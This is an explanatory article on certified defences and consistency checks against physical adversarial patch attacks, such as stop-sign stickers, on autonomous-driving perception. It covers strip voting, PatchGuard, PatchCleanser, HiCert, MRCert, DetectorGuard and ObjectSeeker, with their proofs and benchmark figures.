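# Certified defences and consistency checks against physical attacks on autonomous-driving perception

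## What attacks do these defences face, and how do the two families differ?

A self-driving car uses perception software, most of it built from neural networks, to identify the objects around it from camera images and other sensor readings. A physical adversarial attack is a change to the physical scene, such as a sticker on a stop sign, designed to make this software err. Two families of defence try to stop or detect such attacks. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. A consistency check compares pieces of evidence that should agree, such as an object's label and its motion, and raises an alarm when they do not.

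The stop sign is the standard test case. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a pattern that could pass for graffiti. A network they had trained to classify road signs then labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. They computed the pattern with an optimisation program, which searched for colours that pushed the network towards the wrong label on average over many pictures of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels. This averaging lets the same stickers keep working as a car approaches. The program also kept to colours a printer can reproduce and confined the pattern to sticker-shaped areas.

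### From the camera to the brakes

That network was a classifier that received a picture already cropped to one sign and only had to choose a label. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a whole street scene. For each object it finds, a detector outputs a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class label and a confidence score.

Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) based the conclusion in its title on data from Eykholt's group. Less than a year later, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues adapted their method to YOLO v2, a fast and popular detector, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). YOLO v2 lays a 19 × 19 grid over the image and proposes five boxes per cell, or 1,805 candidates. For each box it estimates the probability that the box holds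 an object, multiplies that by the probability of the likeliest label, and discards the box if the product falls below a threshold. To hide the sign, the attacker has to push the stop-sign score of every candidate box below the threshold, so the optimisation minimises the largest of those scores. Outdoors, a full-sign poster hid the sign in 72.5% of frames and stickers hid it in 63.5%.

After the detector, a tracker links the boxes for each object from frame to frame into a sequence called a track. A prediction module extrapolates the tracks of other road users, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026, *SoK*), who reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception, point out that each module treats the previous module's output as correct. With the stickered sign, the camera records the sticker accurately,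 but the detector fails to report a stop sign, so the planner plans for a street without one.

An attack that fools the sign detector does not necessarily make the car run the sign. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, traced how sensor attacks affect the whole processing chain, and specified that for misdetected signs, the car must have no map data that would reveal the sign. Trackers also tolerate occasional missed detections. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a review of 53 papers on attacks and defences in driving, cite an estimate that even a 98% success rate against a detector may leave the tracker's results unaffected.

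Production cars are harder still to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, surrogate model and car, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. A likely reason is that once the software detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. For example, if there were ten such moments and they were independent, a hiding attack that worked 90% of the time at each would succeed at all ten only 35% of the time. An appearing attack that worked 10% of the time at each would succeed at least once in 65% of cases. When Wang and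 colleagues accounted for this memory, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less.

### Goals and carriers

Most of the research studies attacks with one of three goals. In a hiding attack, the detector misses a real object, as with the sign that vanishes from YOLO's output. In an appearing attack, it reports an object that does not exist. In a misclassification attack, it detects a real object but gives it the wrong label, such as "Speed Limit 45". Some papers call hiding and appearing "disappearance" and "creation". Khan and colleagues add attacks that move an object's bounding box away from its true position without changing its label.

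The attacker's goal determines what evidence the defender can examine. An attack that mislabels a car still leaves a bounding box and a track, but one that hides the car may leave neither.

Printed stickers and posters are the cheapest way to mount a physical attack, and about half of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed worked by changing an object's surface texture. Much of the theory treats these as adversarial patches, meaning attacks confined to one limited region of the image whose pixels the attacker may set freely. Projectors and screens can display the same patterns. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues displayed patches on a moving vehicle with an LCD monitor and with a projector. Attackers can also switch light off, and one attack in Zhang and colleagues' review projects its pattern in short bursts to evade anomaly detectors. Other attackers have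 3D-printed benches, toy cars and traffic cones whose shapes hide them from systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

Attacks on the sensor itself, such as a laser aimed into the lens or sound waves that shake the camera's stabiliser, are a borderline case of physical attack because they distort the measurement without changing the scene. Some defences claim to cover them, while others exclude them.

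Work on these defences usually excludes attacks that alter data inside the car. Man and colleagues give the clearest reason, which is that an attacker who can rewrite camera images on the car's internal network could also rewrite the detector's output or the car's decisions. Catching such an attacker belongs to a different field, intrusion detection. An attacker who uses stickers doesn't need access to the network and needs only a few minutes beside the road.

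### What the attacker may know and do

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change. A white-box attacker knows the complete design of the system, including the network's internal weights. A black-box attacker knows none of this, and typically builds a sticker against a public model, hoping it will also work on the target. Two-thirds of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' review assumed white-box knowledge. This assumption favours the attacker, which makes it a harder test for a defence.

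Research on these attacks commonly uses one of two limits on what the attacker can change. Older work on adversarial examples lets the attacker change every pixel in the image, but only by an amount too small for a person to notice. A patch limit lets the attacker make any change within a small area and none outside it. The patch limit is a better description of a sticker. Faint changes suit physical attacks less well, because a camera may not register a very faint pattern on a real sign, and nobody inside a self-driving car is inspecting the video for oddities. A defence built for one limit may not work for the other.

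An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. If a car checks that objects labelled "person" have tall, narrow boxes, an adaptive attacker optimises the patch to distort the boxes as well as the label. Adaptive attacks are the most important test for any defence without a proof, but researchers have often skipped them. Only three of the eight defence papers in Shen and colleagues' review included any form of adaptive attack.

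Defences also differ in what they provide when they work. Recovery keeps the output correct despite the attack. For example, the car still reports a stop sign. Detection only raises an alarm that something is wrong. It doesn't identify what is really there, so the car must slow down, hand over to a driver or use another source.

### What each family claims

A certified defence gives a guarantee that covers every attack inside its threat model, including attacks nobody has invented. Certified recovery means that *f*(*x′*) = *y* for every *x′* in *A*(*x*), where *x* is the clean image, *A*(*x*) is the set of all images the attacker could turn it into, *f* is the defended model and *y* is the right answer. Certified detection is weaker, requiring only that for every *x′* in *A*(*x*), either *f*(*x′*) = *y* or the model raises an alarm. The proof of either guarantee has to come from the structure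 of the model, because testing cannot cover every attack. Even at a fixed position, a patch of just 10 × 10 colour pixels has 300 values with 256 settings each, which gives roughly 10^722 possible patterns.

The claim covers everything in *A*(*x*), including adaptive attacks, so knowing how the defence works does not help an attacker who stays within the limit. The proof does not cover attacks outside the limit. It also applies to one input at a time and can succeed for one picture of a stop sign but fail for the next, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the proof holds, or certified recall, the share of objects for which it holds. Certification in this sense involves no regulator or inspector, and it does not mean that a car has passed any safety standard.

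Unlike a certified defence, a consistency check relies on the observation that attacks tend to leave contradictions, though no theorem guarantees that they will. The check compares the suspect output either with another source of evidence, ideally an independent one, or with a property the output should always have.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) describes a simple consistency check that runs an ordinary detector and a segmentation network, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on the same image. Detections from the two networks match if their boxes overlap enough and their labels are the same. Suppose the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation network reports eight, and six match. The matched shares are 0.6 and 0.75, and their harmonic mean, 0.67, is the consistency score for that image. A score below a chosen threshold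 triggers the alarm. An attack optimised against one network often affects the other differently, even when it harms both, and this lowers the score. The main experiments altered pixels digitally across the whole image, and only a supplementary test used a physical patch on traffic signs, so the paper gives limited evidence on how well the check detects stickers.

Setting the threshold means trading false alarms against missed attacks, as in all work on alarms. In Chen and colleagues' data, a threshold of 0.75 would set off alarms on clean images, while 0.2 would let attacks through. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of unattacked cases that do. Certified detection needs the false positive rate too, because a model that raised an alarm on every image would satisfy the definition above but be useless.

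Attack success rates and false positive rates mean little without the unit they are counted in. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), an early study of hiding and appearing attacks, counted success by video frame, while other studies count by track or by complete drive past the sign. At 20 frames a second, a false positive rate of 1% per frame produces 12 false alarms a minute, whereas 1% per drive might be tolerable.

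### Where the division comes from, and what it omits

*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) "roughly" sorted earlier defences into certified defences and vision-based consistency checks, then presented its own check, based on the car's motion. It listed seven certified defences and six consistency checks. All seven certified defences addressed 2D camera images, and six of them handled only classification, the easier task of labelling a single picture. Although the counts are similar, much of the certified work had not yet been extended to object detectors, which are what the stickers attack.

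Two years earlier, Shen and colleagues had divided the defences differently. Of the nine they found that were designed specifically for driving, six were consistency checks and three improved the robustness of a model. None came with a guarantee, so the three robustness methods do not belong to the certified family. They called certified robustness unexplored in this field and "highly desired", and warned that extending existing proofs to physical attacks was an open research problem.

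Other reviewers classify the defences differently. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit separate preemptive defences from reactive ones, which puts certified methods in the same group as adversarial training. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) distinguishes robust training from robust inference. Zhang and colleagues use seven classes, only one of which is consistency checks. The others include hardened sensors, sensor fusion, monitors on the planning software and vehicles that share what they detect.

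The largest omissions from the two-family scheme are adversarial training and input cleaning. Adversarial training generates attacks during training and trains the network to give correct outputs despite them. It adds no delay while the car is driving, but *AdROD* (2026) notes that it can overfit to the attacks used in training and generalise poorly to new ones. Input cleaning tries to remove or disrupt the adversarial pattern before the detector receives the image, by blurring the image, masking suspicious regions or rebuilding it with a generative model. Neither approach has to offer a proof or raise an alarm, so certified accuracy and detection rates don't suit them as measures.

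Defences that clean the image can also make errors worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked the network that estimates the distance to the car ahead in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. When the lead car was within 20 metres, their strongest attack shifted the estimate by an average of 34 metres, and randomly resizing and padding the image cut that to 5 metres. When the lead car was 60 to 80 metres away, the attack alone caused an error of about 8 metres, but the same resizing and padding changed this to an error of 21 metres in the opposite direction.

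## How can a defence prove that a patch will not change the answer?

A certified defence has to work against every patch an attacker could print, and there are far too many to test one by one. The proofs therefore use only the patch's size and ignore its pattern. A sticker on a stop sign changes some pixels and leaves the others unchanged. If a defence can count how many of its intermediate results depend on the changed pixels, or can cover those pixels up, it can limit the damage whatever the pattern.

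Most of these proofs share one threat model. The attacker can place a single square patch anywhere in the image, including over the sign, and set its pixels freely. The attacker also knows everything about the defence, while the defender knows only an upper limit on the patch's size. In their basic form, the proofs cover classification, so the image here is cropped to one sign, and the right answer is "stop".

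A 2023 survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, found that all the certified patch defences it covered rely on three techniques: bound propagation, small receptive fields and masking. The oldest, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel the patch could change with the full range of values that pixel could take, then calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could reach, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the label "stop" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no patch in that position can change the answer. These ranges are useful only if the network is specially trained, and that training takes too much computation for detailed images, so later defences use small receptive fields, masking or both.

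### Voting over strips

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, had a classifier vote on an image's label many times, each time seeing only a narrow vertical strip with the rest of the image blanked out. The label with the most votes wins. A 32-pixel-wide picture of a stop sign gives 32 strips, one starting at each column, and strips that reach the right edge wrap around to the left.

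Suppose each strip is *s* columns wide and the patch is *m* columns wide, starting at column *i*. The patch touches every strip that starts between column *i* − *s* + 1 and column *i* + *m* − 1, a total of *m* + *s* − 1 strips. With *s* = 4 and *m* = 5, the patch touches eight strips. The other 24 contain the same pixels as before the attack, so their votes can't change.

Each corrupted vote can cut the lead by two, because it takes a vote from "stop" and gives it to a rival. The patch can therefore cut the lead by at most 2(*m* + *s* − 1), or 16 votes in this case. If "stop" beats "Speed Limit 45" by 25 votes to 7, the worst patch leaves it ahead by 17 to 15, and the defence can certify the image. If the vote is 23 to 9, the worst patch leaves "stop" behind by 15 to 17, and the proof fails. If the vote is 24 to 8, the worst patch produces a tie. The defence breaks ties in favour of the label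 listed earlier, so the proof then holds only if "stop" comes before "Speed Limit 45".

A failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. To overturn a vote of 23 to 9, the attacker would need one patch that flips at least seven of the eight votes to the same wrong label. Some of the strips behind those eight votes contain only a single column of the patch, so their votes may be hard to flip. The proof assumes that all eight can be flipped because it can't check every possible pattern.

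The method gets its name from an earlier one that kept a random scatter of pixels instead of a strip. A patch is more likely to cover part of a random scatter than part of a compact block with the same number of pixels. In an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, four randomly chosen pixels include at least one patch pixel 46% of the time, while a 2 × 2 block overlaps the patch only 25% of the time. There are also too many possible scatters to try them all, so the earlier method estimated the vote from 10,000 to 100,000 samples, and its guarantee held only with high probability. With 32 strips, the defence can run all of them and count the votes exactly.

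A wider strip shows the classifier more of the sign, but the patch then touches more strips. Levine and Feizi found that strips four columns wide worked best in their tests on 32-pixel images. They also let the classifier abstain on a strip or vote for several labels at once. The margin rule stays the same because one strip can still change any label's count by at most one.

### Limiting how far a patch can reach

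An ordinary convolutional network also computes a grid of features, each from one region of the image called its receptive field, and then averages them. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the receptive field is 483 × 483 pixels, which is larger than the 224 × 224 images the network usually receives. Even a small sticker can therefore influence most of the features.

In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of wrong local predictions by 24.5 percentage points, yet 99.9% of the final predictions were wrong. They traced the difference to the averaging step. The attack produced a few extremely large values, which dominated the average.

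PatchGuard fixes both weaknesses. It uses a network with small receptive fields, typically 17 × 17 pixels, so that a patch can corrupt only a small block of neighbouring features. If the patch is *p* pixels wide, the receptive fields are *r* pixels wide and neighbouring fields are *d* pixels apart, the block is at most (*p* + *r* − 1)/*d* features wide, rounded up. For a 32-pixel patch and 17-pixel fields spaced 8 pixels apart, the block is at most 6 × 6 features.

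The defence then replaces averaging with a more secure way of adding up the evidence. For each label, it sets negative evidence to zero, finds the block of features with the most evidence for that label, deletes that block and adds up the rest. It predicts the label with the highest total.

The defence limits the evidence for every wrong label by deleting the block with the most evidence for that label. Suppose the wrong label is "Speed Limit 45". Let *t* be the evidence for it outside the block the patch corrupts, and *e* the evidence inside that block. The attacker controls *e* but not *t*. The deleted block's evidence, *e′*, is at least as large as *e*, so the remaining total, *t* + *e* − *e′*, can't be more than *t*, however strong the attack.

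The score for "stop" is lowest when the attacker wipes out all the "stop" evidence inside the corrupted block and the defence then deletes another block of genuine evidence by mistake. Suppose the clean image has 100 units of evidence for "stop", the patch removes 20, and the mistaken deletion removes another 15, leaving 65. If "Speed Limit 45" has 30 units outside the corrupted block, the attack fails in that position. The defence certifies the image if, for every possible patch position, the lowest possible score for "stop" is higher than the highest possible score for any wrong label.

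*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) called this guarantee "brittle" because a PatchGuard model set up for one patch size has no guarantee against a slightly larger patch. With strip voting, the guarantee weakens more gradually as the patch grows. A vote of 28 to 4, for example, holds against any patch up to eight columns wide, and a closer vote holds only against narrower ones.

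Both methods get their guarantees by limiting what the classifier sees, which lowers accuracy even on images that have not been attacked. A classifier that receives only a strip or a 17-pixel square often can't tell what the object is.

### Covering the patch with masks

Masking avoids this problem by letting the classifier use almost the whole picture. A defender who knew where the sticker was could cover it with a blank square and classify the rest. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives a way to do this without knowing the location.

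The defence starts with a set of masks chosen so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. If neighbouring masks start *s* pixels apart, each must be at least *p* + *s* − 1 pixels wide to guarantee this for a patch *p* pixels wide. For a 224 × 224 image, a 32 × 32 patch and a limit of 36 masks, the masks are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart, with the last row and column moved in to fit the edge. Each mask hides about 8% of the image.

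The algorithm, called double masking, then runs as follows:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks to the image separately and classify the results. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, find the most common label. Take each mask that gave a different label, keep it in place, and add each of the 36 masks as a second mask. If all of these two-mask images get the same label, return it.
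3. If no mask passes that test, return the most common label from step 1.

Suppose a sticker makes the classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45". Most of the 36 masks miss the sticker, so most of the labels are "Speed Limit 45". When a mask covers the sticker, the label is "stop". It stays "stop" whichever second mask is added, so the defence returns "stop".

The proof's one condition is that the classifier gives the clean image the right label under every combination of two masks. With 36 masks, there are 630 different pairs, plus 36 cases in which both masks are in the same place. The proof works because a mask covering the whole patch removes every difference between the attacked image and the clean one, so the classifier receives the same picture in both cases.

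Step 1 can't return a wrong label. At least one mask covers the patch, and the condition guarantees that the image under this mask is labelled "stop". So if all 36 labels agree, they must all be "stop".

Step 2 can't return a wrong label either. Suppose the first mask misses the patch and the classifier outputs "Speed Limit 45". One of the second masks will cover the patch, and the image with both masks must get the label "stop". The two labels then differ, so the defence rejects the first mask.

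The remaining case is step 3, which the algorithm can reach only when the most common label is right. If that label were wrong, the mask that covers the patch would have given a different label in step 1. All of its two-mask images would then be labelled "stop", so step 2 would already have returned "stop".

Double masking works with any classifier because the masks go on the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single labels. The main drawback of double masking is computing time. Xiang and colleagues needed 0.67 seconds per image with 36 masks. A faster setting with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy on ImageNet from 62% to 44%.

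### What certified accuracy measures

The table gives the scores of these four recovery methods, which date from 2019 to 2021. The scores are therefore historical, although later defences still build on double masking. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the defended model labels correctly. Levine and Feizi reported the figures for interval bounds and strip voting, and the other figures come from the papers that introduced each defence.

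| Defence | ImageNet, 2% patch: clean | ImageNet, 2% patch: certified | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch: clean | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | not feasible | not feasible | 47.8% | 30.3% |
| Strip voting | 44.6% | 13.9% | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | 98.7% | 89.1% |

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet means that no square patch within the limit can change its correct answers on that share of the test images. The defence labels another 21.8% correctly when nobody attacks, but the proof fails for them. It gets the remaining 16.1% wrong even without an attack. A recovery defence's certified accuracy can never exceed its clean accuracy, so the weak classifiers behind strip voting and PatchGuard limited both scores. PatchCleanser could use a classifier that scored 84.8% undefended,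 and its own clean accuracy was less than a percentage point lower.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound. Accuracy under a real attack may be higher, since some images without a proof will still be classified correctly. The scores also depend heavily on how hard the task is. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, PatchCleanser certified 96.4% of images against the same 2% patch.

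To compute certified accuracy, the tester needs the right label for every image, but a car on the road doesn't have these labels. The score therefore estimates how often the guarantee would hold on images like those in the test set, and doesn't certify the frame the camera has just recorded.

### Guaranteeing an alarm instead of an answer

Certified detection is easier to prove, because the defence needs only one round of masks. It raises an alarm if any masked image gets a different label from the unmasked image. The proof requires every one-mask version of the clean image to get the right label. If an attack then produces a wrong label, the image whose mask covers the patch still gets the right one, and the disagreement raises the alarm.

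Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with Minority Reports, the earliest defence of this kind, using the same masks. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images. But when they adjusted it to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84%, it certified only around 60%, roughly the same as PatchCleanser. An attacker can also exploit the alarm with a sticker that sets it off every time, which leaves the car without a usable reading of the sign. This is a serious problem if there is no human driver to take over.

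Until recently, masking proofs for detection couldn't certify an image if the classifier mislabelled even one masked version of it. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50 km/h sign that the classifier reads correctly when unmasked, but labels "100 km/h" in some masked versions. An attacker can place a patch under one of the masks that cause this error, and design it so that the classifier also labels the whole image and all the other masked versions "100 km/h". All the labels then agree, so the defence raises no alarm.

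This gap is large. Zhou and colleagues attacked such images with a 32-pixel patch and succeeded on almost all of those from ImageNet and more than a quarter of those from GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The gap also includes nearly every image that the classifier gets wrong without a patch. Of 8,751 misclassified ImageNet images, the classifier labelled only one correctly in all its masked versions.

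The HiCert defence closes much of the gap by using the classifier's confidence. It certifies an image if every wrongly labelled masked version has a confidence below a threshold, such as 0.8. In use, it raises an alarm if any masked version disagrees with the original label, or agrees with it but has a confidence below the threshold.

Suppose an attack makes the classifier output "100 km/h". The mask that covers the patch hides everything the attacker controls, so the masked picture is the same as it would be for the clean sign. If the classifier gives that picture any other label, such as "50 km/h", the disagreement triggers the alarm. If it labels the picture "100 km/h", the certificate guarantees that its confidence is below 0.8. The attacker can't raise that confidence, so the low confidence triggers the alarm.

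With the threshold at 0.8 and a 2% patch, HiCert certified 82.0% of ImageNet images and had a clean accuracy of 82.5%. It certified 91.7% of the traffic signs and had a clean accuracy of 97.5% on them. The older rule, which checks only for agreement, certified 69.3% of the ImageNet images and 74.3% of the traffic signs with the same classifiers.

These figures leave out false alarms, because the clean accuracy is that of the underlying classifier and counts an image as correct even if the alarm sounds. Xiang and colleagues' survey had already criticised several earlier detection papers for this. The next table shows how the results on ImageNet change as the threshold rises. Its false positive rate counts only correctly classified clean images, and its last column gives the share of all images that are correctly classified, certified and free of alarms.

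| Rule | Certified accuracy | False positive rate | Correct, certified and no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

HiCert therefore extends the guarantee largely by raising the alarm more often. In return, labels that pass without an alarm are more reliable. On clean images, 97.5% of them were right at a threshold of 0.8, compared with 91.3% under the older rule. A false alarm may do little harm if the car can respond by checking a map or waiting for the next frame, but if it has to brake, a false-alarm rate near 50% would make the defence unusable.

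### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

The certificates described so far start from a clean image, but a car has only the current frame, which may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for certified recovery, building on an argument from Yatsura and colleagues (2023). If the frame is a clean image with a patch added, changing the pixels in the patched area could restore the clean image. So if the defence can prove that no single patch added to the frame would change its answer, that answer must be the same as for the clean image.

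Strip voting can use this argument directly, since a large enough lead is a proof whether or not the frame already contains a patch. Double masking can't, because without the true label, its certificate would require every two-mask image to get the same label as the unmasked frame. For example, if a stop sign that was certified when clean now carries a sticker that makes the classifier read "Speed Limit 45", covering the sticker with a mask brings back "stop". That label disagrees with the unmasked frame's, so the certificate fails. The same happens with every successful attack on an image that was certified when clean.

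MRCert gets around this by using up to four masks at a time:

- If every pair of masks leaves the frame's original label unchanged, MRCert returns that label.
- Otherwise, it looks for a single mask after which no further pair of masks changes the label. Such a mask has probably removed the only patch, so MRCert returns the label under that mask.
- If it finds none, it looks for two masks with the same property, in case there are two patches. If that fails too, it returns the original label.

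To issue a certificate, MRCert repeats whichever test the frame passed, with one more mask. If the frame seems clean, its label must stay the same under every combination of three masks. If it seems to contain one patch, its recovered label must stay the same under every combination of three further masks. The extra mask accounts for the extra patch in Yatsura's argument.

If a clean test image gets the right label under every combination of four masks, the proof guarantees that MRCert will correctly label and certify both the image and every version of it with one patch. The share of test images that meet this condition is the round-trip certified accuracy. On ImageNet, with a 16-pixel patch covering about 0.5% of the image, MRCert had a clean accuracy of 81.3%, a certified accuracy of 57.8% and a round-trip certified accuracy of 38.7%. With a 32-pixel patch, which covers 2%, the clean accuracy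 stayed at 81.3%, but the certified and round-trip figures fell to 39.5% and 15.6%.

Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with *PatchCURE* (2023), which extends double masking to a network's intermediate features. PatchCURE had higher certified accuracy, at 63.5% and 53.4% for the two patch sizes, but can't provide round-trip certificates. A recent voting defence could provide them for 30.5% and 12.1% of images, but its clean accuracy was only 71.4%. The researchers also attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches. Among the patched images that fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1%, and PatchCURE for none.

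An MRCert certificate applies only if the frame is clean or contains one patch within the size limit. It guarantees only that the label matches the one MRCert would have given the clean picture, so if MRCert would have misread the clean sign, the certified label is also wrong. Certification is also slow, taking 34 hours on one graphics card for the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

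### What one certificate covers

Each certificate applies to a single input, so the proof has to succeed separately for every frame the camera records as the car approaches a stop sign. A strip vote may be 25 to 7 in one frame and 23 to 9 in the next. The certificates in this section also cover only the label of a cropped picture. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker attempt the further proofs needed for finding the sign in a street scene.

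Each certificate covers only patches within a stated limit, and changing that limit can greatly change certified accuracy. For PatchCleanser on ImageNet, enlarging the patch from 2% of the image to a quarter of it lowered certified accuracy from 62.1% to 20.5%. Shape also matters. In a test on 500 images, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but only 49.8% against any rectangle of up to the same area. Splitting one 2% square into two 1% squares cut certified accuracy from 63.2% to 45.8%. Eykholt and colleagues used several separate stickers on the stop sign, which a certificate for one small square doesn't cover.

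Within its limit, however, a certificate holds even if the attacker knows the positions of the masks, the width of the strips and the weights of the network. Defences without a proof have often failed once attackers studied them. Levine and Feizi cite one that smoothed suspicious parts of the image. It was the best practical defence on ImageNet until researchers designed an attack against it that cut its accuracy to 14%. Strip voting certified almost the same share of images, 13.9%, and no attack with a patch of the certified size can push its accuracy on those test images below that figure.

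## How much of a driving scene can be certified?

Certifying a detector is harder than certifying a classifier. A proof for a classifier only has to show that its one answer per image can't change, but a detector outputs a list of boxes of any length. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian only has to remove one box. The patch doesn't even have to touch the pedestrian, because detectors also use an object's surroundings as evidence. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, cite one attack in which a patch hid objects far away from it, and another that worked with a 20 × 20 pixel patch in the corner of the image.

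The proof also needs a definition of a correct box. Tests of detectors usually accept a box if it has the right label and its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is above 0.5. The IoU is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. This standard can be unreasonable under attack. If a patch covers a pedestrian's legs, even a very good detector may find only the upper body. Work on certified detectors therefore mostly uses the intersection over area (IoA), which is the share of the true box that the reported box covers. It usually requires only an IoA above zero, so a box that covers any part of the pedestrian counts.

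Each certificate applies to one object. If the proof succeeds for two of the five cars in a frame, the certified recall for that frame is 40%.

### DetectorGuard: an alarm for unexplained objects

One way to certify a detector would be to run a certified classifier on every part of the image. But when Xiang and Mittal wrote, the best of these classifiers lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. A detector built from more than a thousand such decisions per image would report objects all over an empty road. DetectorGuard instead uses the certified classifier only to check an ordinary detector:

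1. Run an ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, and keep its boxes.
2. Build an objectness map, a grid that marks where the image seems to contain an object of any kind.
3. For each box, erase the marks inside it. If the remaining marks form a dense cluster, raise the alarm. Otherwise, output the ordinary detector's boxes.

DetectorGuard computes its map with a network that has small receptive fields, like the one in PatchGuard. Each receptive field is 33 pixels wide, and neighbouring fields are 8 pixels apart, so a 416 × 416 image gives a grid of 48 × 48 features. A window of 8 × 8 features slides over this grid. At each position, the classifier sets negative evidence to zero and adds up the evidence for each type of object and for "background". Each cell collects the scores of all the windows that contain it. DetectorGuard marks a cell if its highest score for any type of object exceeds a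 threshold, and discards the label.

In step 3, marks without a box trigger the alarm because they suggest that an attack has hidden an object. A box without marks usually means that the weaker classifier has missed an object, so DetectorGuard accepts the box. Xiang and Mittal could therefore tune the map to rarely mark empty background, even if it then missed many objects. With YOLOv4, the alarm sounded on 1.7% of the unattacked images in KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a car.

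The proof depends on setting negative evidence to zero, so the most an attacker can do is reduce the evidence to zero in the features the patch affects. A 32-pixel patch can affect a block of at most 8 × 8 features. For every possible patch position, the certification procedure removes the evidence in the affected block, rebuilds the map and checks whether a dense cluster remains inside the object's true box. The object is certified if a cluster remains every time and the detector finds the object when there is no attack. An attacker then can't hide the object without setting off the alarm, which sounds if the detector reports no box over the cluster. The only way to prevent the alarm is to let the detector report a box that covers part of the object.

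This guarantee doesn't cover the label or the exact box. Because the map contains no labels, a box labelled "car" can account for the marks a pedestrian leaves. The guarantee also doesn't cover appearing attacks. If a patch makes the detector report a pedestrian on an empty road, the map has no marks there, and DetectorGuard passes the false pedestrian on.

Xiang and Mittal argue that a partial box is often enough, since a car that detects part of a pedestrian, or mistakes another car for a pedestrian, can still stop. That argument works for obstacles but not for traffic signs, where the label matters. For signs, they suggest passing each box to a certified classifier. The two proofs don't combine automatically, because the classifier's certificate applies to a fixed crop, while DetectorGuard's guarantee still allows the attacker some control over where the edges of the box fall.

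Against a patch covering 0.6% of the image, DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 had a certified recall on KITTI of only 30.6% when the patch was far from the object, 10.9% when it was close and 2.1% when it was on the object. Xiang and Mittal repeated the test with a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images. The figures hardly changed, at 32.0%, 11.1% and 2.1%, so the main limit was the objectness map. An object that the map misses on a clean image cannot be certified. Small objects are also a problem, because 44.6% of the objects in KITTI are smaller than the patch.

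### ObjectSeeker: blanking out half the image

Masking the patch avoids the need for a weaker classifier. PatchCleanser does this for single labels, but the defender must choose masks large enough to cover the expected patch. For object detectors, *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses a set of masks that doesn't depend on the patch's size or shape.

ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal evenly spaced lines across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image and blanks out opposite sides of the line in them. It then runs an ordinary detector on all 120 copies and on the original. If a line doesn't cross the patch, the patch is completely blanked out in one of that line's two copies. If the patch is on a wall to the left of a parked car, a line between them removes the patch and leaves the whole car visible. If the patch is on the car's rear door,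 a line just in front of it leaves the bonnet and front wheel, and the detector has to recognise the car from those.

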